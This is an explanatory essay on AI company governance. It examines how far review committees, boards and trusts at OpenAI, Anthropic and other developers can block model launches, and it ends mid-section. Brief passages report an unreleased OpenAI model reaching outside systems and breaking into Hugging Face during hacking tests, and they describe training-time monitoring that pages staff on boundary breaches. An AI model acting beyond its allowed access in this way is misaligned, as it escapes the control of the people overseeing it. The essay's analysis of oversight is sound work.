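# Binding Power for Internal AI Review Committees to Block Model Launches

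## What does it mean for a review committee to block a launch?

A review committee at an AI company is a standing group that examines new models and features before the company releases them. Its members may be managers, directors or outsiders. Most of these committees can only advise the executives, who make the decision. A few can delay a release or stop it. The two kinds look much the same from outside until a committee objects, as one did in January 2026 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

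### The Expert Council and adult mode

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*, the council had eight outside members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that the members' role was "to advise us" and added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

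Hours after that announcement, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, and every member opposed it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get access to it. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

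OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with software, but the software's error rate supported the worry about minors. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports the Journal's finding that the software at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that error rate would let through as many as 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

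In early March OpenAI postponed the launch. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* quotes a spokesperson who attributed the delay to "work that is a higher priority for more users", which is unrelated to the council. Later that month the company shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, gives several causes. Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that engineers struggled to filter out. Staff and advisers objected, and some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The law professor Gus Hurwitz told Axios, in *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), that he would look at it first as a business decision. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar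 opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) noted that adult mode still had no launch date in September.

The council got the outcome it wanted, and its warnings may well have helped, but it did not block the launch. OpenAI kept working on adult mode for about two months after the council unanimously objected, and stopped when its executives had their own reasons to. A committee with the power to block would have halted the launch in January, whatever the investors thought, and would have had a say in any restart. OpenAI can still revive adult mode at any time without a council vote.

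### From training to launch

Adult mode was a new feature of an existing product, but much of review committees' work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A developer first trains such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well. The developer then refines it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The company's own staff usually use the model next, for instance to write code or run experiments, which is called internal deployment. Launch comes last, and may reach the whole public or only selected customers. OpenAI groups its safeguards into a similar sequence of research, internal deployment and external deployment, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

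A committee that can block only launches has no authority over the first two stages, where things can also go wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal tests of its hacking ability. No customer had access to that model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tightened its controls. Anyone designing a committee therefore has to decide whether its power to block should begin before launch.

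The leading companies publish their rules for these decisions in a safety framework, which lists the risks a company tests for, the levels of ability that call for extra precautions, and the people who decide. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two such levels, or capability thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a launch. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for the first time. *Path to Astra* explains that the company did so because the model, Astra, could use the right tools and access to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

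These frameworks are partly a response to law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). But the company still writes its own framework and can change it. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it publicly acknowledges the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully rise. If a committee's power rests only on a framework, the company can remove that power by changing the text.

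### Four kinds of body

People in this field use "committee", "board" and "council" loosely, and a body's name is a poor guide to who sits on it or whom it answers to.

A management advisory group consists of the company's own staff. In OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, leaders from across the company recommend what safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation. Insiders have the best access to information, but they work for the people whose plans they review. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that senior management or the directors can disband an internal body at will, and that its members have less protection if they argue for unwelcome measures.

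A board committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is a small group of directors that the full board has given a task. Directors have authority over management because the board can replace the chief executive. Their weakness is limited knowledge, since many work part-time and depend on what management tells them.

An outside advisory council, such as the Expert Council, brings in people whose careers do not depend on the company. Such councils have tended not to last. Google shut down its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council a week after announcing it, amid protests over its membership. At Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned in 2022 when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

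The last kind is a trust or foundation that controls seats on the board of directors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of its stock market listing, gives the trust general authority to elect and remove directors who together make up a majority of the board. This power is large but indirect, because trustees only choose the people who supervise the executives, which is a slow way to stop a particular launch. It also depends on the trustees filling their seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the trust could elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant. That left the trust's directors with three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive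 could break a tie.

### A scale of power

A review committee's power is easier to judge by what happens after it says no than by what kind of body it is. An outside council, for example, may have no power at all or, with the right contract, more than any insider. There are roughly five possibilities for what happens after a no, from weakest to strongest.

1. Advice. The executives may disregard the objection and need not explain themselves. The Expert Council was in this position.

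2. Advice that the executives must answer in writing. They can still refuse, but someone has to give a reason and put a name to it. American transport safety works this way: when the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, federal law gives the Secretary 90 days to reply formally, and the reply may be a refusal. Under such a rule OpenAI would have had to write down, in January, why it thought its age checks were good enough.

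3. Required approval that a higher body can override. The launch needs the committee's consent, and if the committee withholds it, the executives have to go over its head. Schuett and colleagues describe one version, in which the board of directors can overrule the committee only by matching the majority with which the committee voted. Against a unanimous objection like the Expert Council's, a single dissenting director would be enough to keep the launch on hold.

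4. A veto that no one in the company can override. The nearest example is Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on whether particular posts may stay on Facebook and Instagram. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board with binding decisions, and its decisions concern content, not the launch of models. Even a veto like this has limits. An outside board cannot physically make a company comply, and the worst legal consequence of defying it is liability for breach of contract.

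5. Power to order changes as well as to stop. In the United States, the institutional review boards that vet research on human subjects can approve a study, reject it or require modifications before they approve it. A committee with similar authority over adult mode could have told OpenAI to replace its age estimates with identity checks and come back.

The fifth step, the power to order changes, doesn't quite fit the sequence, because a committee could have that power and still be overridden. It ranks highest because a committee that can only approve or reject a launch will often hesitate to reject it. Stopping a whole product over one fixable fault is drastic, and executives will be quick to point that out.

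### Why a "binding recommendation" is not a contradiction

A binding recommendation is a committee finding that management must follow unless a named higher body overrules it by a stated procedure. That puts it on the third step. The finding is binding on the managers who want to launch, but it remains a recommendation to the higher body, usually the board of directors, which may reject it through that procedure.

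In practice, binding power mainly changes what happens when nobody acts. If everyone above the committee stays silent, the product ships despite ordinary advice against it, but waits if the committee has issued a binding recommendation. The executives then have to persuade the directors to act, whereas under an advisory system the committee has to persuade them, often late and after the launch date is public.

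This works only if the higher body is separate from the people who want the launch. If the rules let the chief executive overrule the committee, the chief executive could announce a product, hear the committee's objection and dismiss it, leaving the committee with only the power to advise. A board that never refuses its chief executive would produce nearly the same result, but more slowly.

### What the power needs in order to work

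To stop a launch, a review committee needs four practical things in place beyond the wording of its charter. The adult mode case shows why each is hard to do without.

The first is a trigger, a defined event that obliges the company to bring a launch to the committee. Astra's hacking ability is the easy case because OpenAI already had a capability threshold for it. Adult mode is harder. The danger came from what OpenAI would permit and to whom, rather than from a new level of ability, so a trigger tied only to capability thresholds would probably have missed it.

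The committee also needs a way to stop a launch, and someone who controls the release must have a duty to obey the committee. Engineering need not be a major obstacle. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has a mechanism that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A company has to decide who may give that instruction, and whether the committee may.

A committee also needs regular reports, because it can act on a 12% error rate only if someone has to tell it the figure in time. The Expert Council got its briefing on adult mode about three months after Altman had publicly announced the feature. OpenAI already produces Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and has added Safeguards Reports on the protections around that model. Documents like these could go to a committee on a fixed schedule.

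The last part is a written record of what the committee decided, on what evidence, who dissented and what the company then did. The public knows about the January vote through the Wall Street Journal. One press account puts the error rate at 12% and another at about 10%, and the explanations for the retreat range from product priorities to nervous investors. With a record written at the time, a director or a regulator could check which reasons OpenAI's executives acted on, and whether the council's objection was one of them.

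## Who has the last word at the leading AI companies?

In nearly every published framework, the chief executive or a handful of senior executives makes the final decision on a launch. The companies differ in whom those executives must consult first and in whether anyone can reverse the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed procedures. OpenAI has a review committee that advises one person, while Anthropic has no standing review committee but requires two people to sign off.

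### A launch at OpenAI, step by step

OpenAI describes its procedure in Appendix B of the April 15, 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Suppose a team wants to release a model that is unusually good at biology. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, so the team first has to run a set of automated tests on it. The testers try to find the most a determined attacker could do with the model, for instance by using a version that almost never refuses a request. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group.

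The advisory group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold. If the evidence is too thin, the group can ask for a "deep dive", which might mean laboratory studies or testing by outside experts.

If the group concludes that the model has reached "High" for biology, OpenAI needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm in this launch, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the residual risk. After reviewing both reports, the advisory group can recommend the launch, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The options do not include recommending against a launch without suggesting a way to fix the problem.

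The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and require reports about it, and the full board can reverse it or order a different course.

### How much the Safety Advisory Group can do

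OpenAI's advisory group depends heavily on the leadership it advises, which appoints its members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. The framework has no voting rule, so if most members objected to a launch and the chair did not, the chair's view could go forward as the group's recommendation.

The group also cannot delay a launch by declining to give an opinion. Appendix B allows leadership to decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This rule is reasonable in that a group able to delay indefinitely would have a veto that nobody had openly granted it, and an unfinished review might hold up an urgent safety fix. But OpenAI could have prevented this by setting a deadline and sending the matter to the board if the group had made no recommendation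 by then. Instead, the rule lets the chief executive launch a model before the group has finished its review.

The group does decide a few things itself, though not whether a model launches. It has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. It also approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a given ability could lead to mass harm. These powers are useful because they shape what comes up for review and what the testers look for.

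OpenAI's commitment to hold back a "High" model until its safeguards are sufficient may not constrain the chief executive any more than Appendix B does, even though it applies to everyone at the company. The advisory group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, but leadership can reject its assessment and accept the remaining risk. A chief executive who honestly disagreed with the group could launch the biology model and maintain that OpenAI had kept its commitment.

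The Safety Advisory Group is therefore on the first step of the scale of power (advice), with some features of the second. OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and for major launches it publishes its own reasons for going ahead. A true second-step rule would also require the chief executive to answer the group's objection in writing, which Appendix B does not do.

The staff who do the testing are another weak point, because the group is only as well informed as the reports it receives. According to the Financial Times, in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Either way, Appendix B gives the team no role by name, so OpenAI could reorganize it without changing the text of the decision procedure.

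### The Safety and Security Committee and the board

The Safety and Security Committee oversees OpenAI's safety decisions on behalf of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under Appendix B, the committee can look into OpenAI's processes, review decisions and demand information, but only the full board may reverse a decision. But the conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring allow the committee itself to halt a release.

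The full board can reverse a launch decision and "mandate a revised course of action", so the directors could send the biology model back with instructions rather than refuse it. But the board acts after the chief executive does, and if it does nothing, the launch goes ahead. Appendix B does not require leadership to tell the directors before a launch, or to alert them when it has rejected the advisory group's recommendation. Directors who learned of a disagreement from the news would be reversing a launch that had already happened, which would be too late for a model that customers can download and keep.

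OpenAI's history also gives directors a reason to hesitate. The board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Reversing a single launch is a much smaller act than firing a chief executive and might provoke much less resistance. Still, directors who remember 2023 know they can lose their seats for using their formal power over the chief executive.

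### The second framework and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 in response to Californian and European rules, does not change the company's main decision procedure. It refers readers to Appendix B of the older framework for details of who approves a launch. When OpenAI published the new document, it described the older framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

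The newer document does add that, for European purposes, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee the risks that the framework covers. OpenAI does not specify whether they could stop a launch in Europe against the parent company's wishes, and "oversight" could mean anything from reading a report to refusing consent. The company also commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. This brings OpenAI closer to the second step, because someone has to write down the case for launching, but that person can still leave the advisory group's objections unanswered.

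The chief executive faces few checks on changing the two documents, because OpenAI does not require directors to approve a change before it takes effect. Changes to the Preparedness Framework follow the same process as launches: the advisory group reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, the chief executive decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Material changes to the newer framework go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish directors "for oversight".

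A larger revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is under way. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability. Eleven days later it promised to "evolve" the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) traces that decision to Astra and to an unreleased OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". No rewritten Preparedness Framework had appeared by early December, so the April 2025 text is still in force.

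OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached "Critical". But Astra reached that level before the update, and OpenAI rated it under the old rules.

The changes announced so far cover how OpenAI trains and monitors its models but include almost nothing about who approves a launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that "we" halted part of the company's training for two weeks, and mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board. Under a rule in the same paper, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

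This works like a binding recommendation on a very small scale, since the staff on call can act without first persuading the chief executive. OpenAI has no equivalent for launches. If it did, an objection from the advisory group would keep the biology model off the market until somebody resolved it.

### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic has changed its framework several times in 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main decision document is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models and some that it uses only internally.

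Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for gaps and weak arguments, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the internal feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to train or launch models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of outsiders that elects most of the board.

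Anthropic has no exact equivalent of OpenAI's advisory group. The staff who comment on a draft have no collective vote, while the officer shares in the decision. The officer's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", which on a natural reading means that a launch needs the consent of both the officer and the chief executive.

If that reading is right, the Responsible Scaling Officer can block a launch alone. But Anthropic's policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. It also doesn't say who appoints the officer, how long the appointment lasts or who can end it. If the chief executive could replace the officer, the veto would last only as long as the chief executive tolerated it. Anthropic could close these gaps by adding two sentences to the policy, one sending disagreements to the board and another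 requiring the board's consent to remove the officer.

Anthropic can also launch a model between Risk Reports, since the reports don't accompany each new model. If the new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analyzed publicly, the company must publish a separate analysis at launch, but the policy does not require the board or the trust to approve that analysis. So under the ordinary procedure, directors and trustees mostly learn of decisions after executives have made them.

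### The one case where the board and the trust must approve

The strongest check in Anthropic's policy is an exception to the usual sign-off. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems across the industry, including its own, pose a high level of risk, it might still want to go ahead because rivals already offer equally dangerous models and one more adds little risk. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. When such an argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must each explicitly approve the Risk Report, as well as the chief executive and the officer signing it.

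The exception rightly applies to the argument that "someone else will do it anyway." Any company in a race can make that argument, and the people competing are badly placed to judge it. The exception became more important in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy and dropped its earlier commitment to hold back models that lacked the required safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. Comparisons with rivals can now affect the decision, and this clause takes that decision away from the executives.

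It is less clear how often the trust's approval would be required, because someone has to decide whether the comparison with rivals played a major role. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Officer interpret the policy, so the officer could find that the comparison was only a minor consideration and that approval was unnecessary. The policy avoids this problem in its rule on outside review. A highly capable model requires that review if the public version of its Risk Report leaves out important information, and any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that it does. Anthropic could let the trust invoke the approval rule in the same way.

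The board can also change the rule. The chief executive and the officer propose amendments to the policy, which the board must approve "in consultation with" the trust. A board that wanted to launch a model over the trustees' objection could consult them and then delete the clause. Anthropic would have to publish the new version by the day it took effect. Anthropic's rule is still stricter than OpenAI's, because directors have to approve an amendment before it takes effect.

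In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust further powers. The trustees can demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and receive regular briefings. None of these powers lets them block a launch. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the executives have usually made their decision. A harsh review would embarrass the company and might influence the next decision.

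### What the trust can do through the board

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, describes Anthropic's trust as able to stop company decisions. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust can do this only when the exception for marginal risk is invoked. For other decisions, the trustees have to work through the directors they elect.

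Since Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026, its seven founders have jointly held a special class of shares with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them elect three of the seven directors. The trust still elects the other four. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their shares vote in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a limit on the trust's control of one of its four seats, held by a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the matter to an employee vote.

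That limit could matter in a close dispute, because the trust's side has only four of the seven directors. If the trustees want to stop a launch but the designated director supports the executives, the trustees can try to replace that director. The nominating committee may then refer the removal to the employees, many of whom have worked on the model and own shares in the company. The employees might well side with the trustees, as Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI risk. Whatever the outcome, the vote would take time, and the product could be on sale before it ended.

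The trustees are independent in one respect, because they choose their own successors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported the latest appointment in October 2026. Stubbs joined Neil Shah, the chair, who works in global health, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and national security specialist Richard Fontaine. One seat was still empty a week later. Outsiders cannot fully assess how secure the trustees are, because the trust's governing agreement is not public. loops presumes the agreement lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, having found no such mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation.

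Nobody has yet seen these arrangements operate in a public company under pressure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The same test is fair for the trust, because a trustee who replaces a director over a lucrative launch will face complaints from shareholders whom the trustees did not have to consider before November.

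### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

The other five companies wrote less about who decides. Their 2025 frameworks are a useful comparison, although later editions may have given the decision to someone else.

Google DeepMind came closest to requiring a committee's consent. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 allowed the general release of a model that had reached one of the company's thresholds only after a "corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. The framework listed three internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council, as examples of the bodies that approve the company's response when a model approaches a threshold. It did not specify what would happen if the chief executive disagreed with a council. A required approval with no stated override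 could be a real veto or a formality, depending on who sits on the council and who can remove its members.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 leaves the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, after staff prepare an assessment and a recommendation.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, assigns the decision to a "leadership team" that it does not identify further. That team can approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Management therefore holds the powers described in the fifth step on the scale. The Oversight Board, Meta's outside body for content decisions, has no part in the process.

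Under Amazon's February 2025 framework, the staff who run the tests report any model that exceeds a threshold to the senior vice president in charge of building it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and decides whether to launch. This arrangement is awkward because the senior vice president's team wants to launch the model.

xAI, the developer of Grok, named no deciding body at all. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 provides for "risk owners", individuals responsible for reducing particular risks, without stating who approves a launch or who could prevent one.

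| Company and text | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Testing staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Full board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release under the attorneys general's conditions | Advisory group: step 1, with some of step 2 |
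| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts | No committee; staff comment on the draft | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No procedure in the policy; board and trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Trust: no say in ordinary cases, step 3 in the exception |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Testing staff | None named | A "corporate governance body" | None named | Possibly step 3; override unstated |
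| Microsoft, February 2025 | Testing staff | Staff | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | None named | Step 1 |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams | Internal reviewers | A "leadership team" | None named | Step 1 |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Testing staff | None named | Senior leadership | None named | Step 1 |
| xAI, August 2025 | None named | None named | None named | None named | No body to place |

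Going by these texts, OpenAI is the only one of the seven companies where a body below the full board clearly has the power to stop a launch without the chief executive being able to override it. That body, the Safety and Security Committee, gets this power from the attorneys general's conditions rather than from OpenAI's own framework.

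## What makes a committee's decision binding?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts the board of directors in charge of a corporation's business. Everyone else in the company, including any review committee, has only the authority that the board passes down. A board that gives a committee the power to block launches can later take it back, and the committee has no right to object. A company can make its own exception to section 141(a) only in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state.

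A committee of directors starts from a stronger position than a committee of staff. Under section 141(c), the board can delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee of directors, and executives must then obey the committee as they would the board. But the full board can still dissolve the committee, so how binding a committee's decision is depends on how hard it is for the board to take away the committee's power.

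### Can a company bind itself?

Schuett and colleagues consider it "very difficult, if not impossible" to make an internal ethics board's decisions legally binding. An outside board is a separate legal entity, so it can sign a contract in which the company agrees to follow the board's decisions or face penalties. An internal board is part of the company, so it has no such contract.

When a committee's power comes only from the company's own decisions, nobody has the right to enforce what the committee decides. If OpenAI's chief executive overruled the Safety Advisory Group, its members could resign or protest, but they would have no contract to enforce in court. Some internal bodies do make decisions that others can enforce. The quality control unit at an American drug manufacturer consists of the company's own employees, but when it rejects a batch of medicine, the company cannot lawfully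 sell that batch, because federal regulations give the unit that authority and the government enforces them.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee avoids the problem differently. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally separate from the company that launches the models. Although the members are insiders by any ordinary standard, the foundation and the company can sign a contract with each other.

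Outside boards raise separate legal problems. In 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down an agreement that required the investment bank Moelis & Company to get its founder's consent for a long list of board decisions. The court held that restrictions this sweeping belonged in the certificate of incorporation. Legislators responded with section 122(18), which lets a corporation promise a stockholder not to take certain actions without the approval of a named person or body. The state's supreme court later reversed the ruling because the challenge had come too late. An ethics board that owns no shares cannot rely on section 122(18), so a careful company would also put the board's veto in its certificate, or sell the board a share.

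### Seven sources of power

A committee's power to block a launch can come from seven places, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Source of the power | Who can take it away | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | Whoever may amend the policy, often the chief executive | Management; a regulator, if the company has published the policy |
| Board resolution | The board, at any meeting | The board, by disciplining executives |
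| Certificate of incorporation | The board and the stockholders together | Stockholders, in court |
| Contract with an outside body | Both parties together | The outside body, in court |
| Special voting shares | Usually only the holder, by giving them up | The holder, by replacing directors or refusing consent |
| Agreement with a regulator | Both sides together | The regulator, in court |
| Statute | The legislature | The government |

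An internal policy would have almost no legal force without state laws that hold companies to their promises. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law by releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish. By the same logic, a company that promised in its framework never to launch a model without its committee's approval would break state law if it launched one without that approval.

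The company could avoid this by amending the framework first, or by promising less from the start. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of nonprofit lawyers who campaign on OpenAI's structure, suspects OpenAI of promising less. The group calls the company's Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and says it omits, among other things, the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The new document does cross-reference the old approval procedure, but a court might not treat that as a promise.

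A board resolution gives a committee real power over management, since an executive who defies it can lose their job, but the resolution does not protect the committee from the board itself. Stockholders can sue directors who ignore their duty to monitor serious risks, but a director who openly votes to shrink a committee has not obviously ignored that duty.

A certificate of incorporation is harder to change because an amendment needs a stockholder vote as well as the board's support. This protects the committee most when ownership is spread out, because a few founders or investors who hold most of the votes can approve the amendment themselves. Stockholders who want the revenue from a launch are also unlikely to sue if the committee loses its veto.

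A contract with an outside body, the arrangement behind Meta's Oversight Board, gives the right to sue to someone who may want to use it. But the outside body loses no money when a company launches a dangerous model, so a court might award it almost nothing in ordinary damages. Schuett and colleagues suggest contractual penalties, but American courts often refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment. A better clause would have the company agree in advance that a judge may order it to stop the launch.

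Special voting shares let their holder choose directors regardless of how many ordinary shares it owns. The OpenAI Foundation holds such shares, called Class N. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the foundation could sell its entire 26% stake in the company and still control the board. Other stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). They could use this power to punish directors who had blocked a profitable launch, but they could not choose the replacements.

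### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI's committee draws on almost all of these sources because California and Delaware insisted on it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and by 2024 it wanted to reorganize its business to raise more money from investors. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed both states not to object. Their conditions appear in a memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on October 27, 2025, and in a statement of no objection that Delaware issued the next day. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main Delaware terms, which are nearly identical to California's.

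The reorganization left the foundation in control of a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and launches the models. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

#### The power to halt a release

Under both agreements, the Safety and Security Committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Suppose OpenAI's testers find that a new model is below the "High" threshold for biology, and the chief executive approves the launch. The committee could still stop the launch if, for instance, it distrusted the tests. Without those words, executives could reply that the model was below the threshold and the committee had no grounds to interfere. They could also reduce the committee's power by raising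 the thresholds, which OpenAI's chief executive can do without the directors' prior consent.

Because the committee can require changes as well as stop a release, it has the power described in the fifth step of the scale. Neither agreement gives the company's executives or its board a way to overrule the committee. The foundation's full board might be able to overrule it, since the committee is part of that board.

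California's memorandum also requires the foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could be stronger than the power to halt, since a launch would have to wait for approval even if the committee did nothing. It is unclear whether OpenAI's launches need this approval. The memorandum ties the approval right to what the committee did before the reorganization, and cites a board resolution of September 15, 2024 for the committee's powers. Neither the resolution nor the contract is public. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the resolution and the relevant part of the contract, and to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a stock market listing.

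#### The duty to consider only the mission

On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The states had OpenAI put this rule in the company's certificate of incorporation, and the company cannot amend that part without the foundation's written approval.

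The rule protects directors who want to stop a launch. At an ordinary company they would have to explain to stockholders why they gave up the revenue, but at OpenAI they can answer that the certificate forbids them to consider it. The rule does much less to restrain directors who want to launch, because they can argue, perhaps sincerely, that humanity benefits from better medicine and cheaper software, or from OpenAI staying ahead of less careful rivals.

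The rule's reach also depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. Bracy notes that the company's certificate leaves the phrase undefined. Executives could have called adult mode, for example, a question of product policy, while the committee could have called it a danger to minors. In the memorandum, the phrase includes all actions and decisions that the committee's members take in that role. Not For Private Gain treats this wording as a definition. If that reading is correct, the committee could bring a disputed feature within the rule just by taking it up.

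#### Notice of changes

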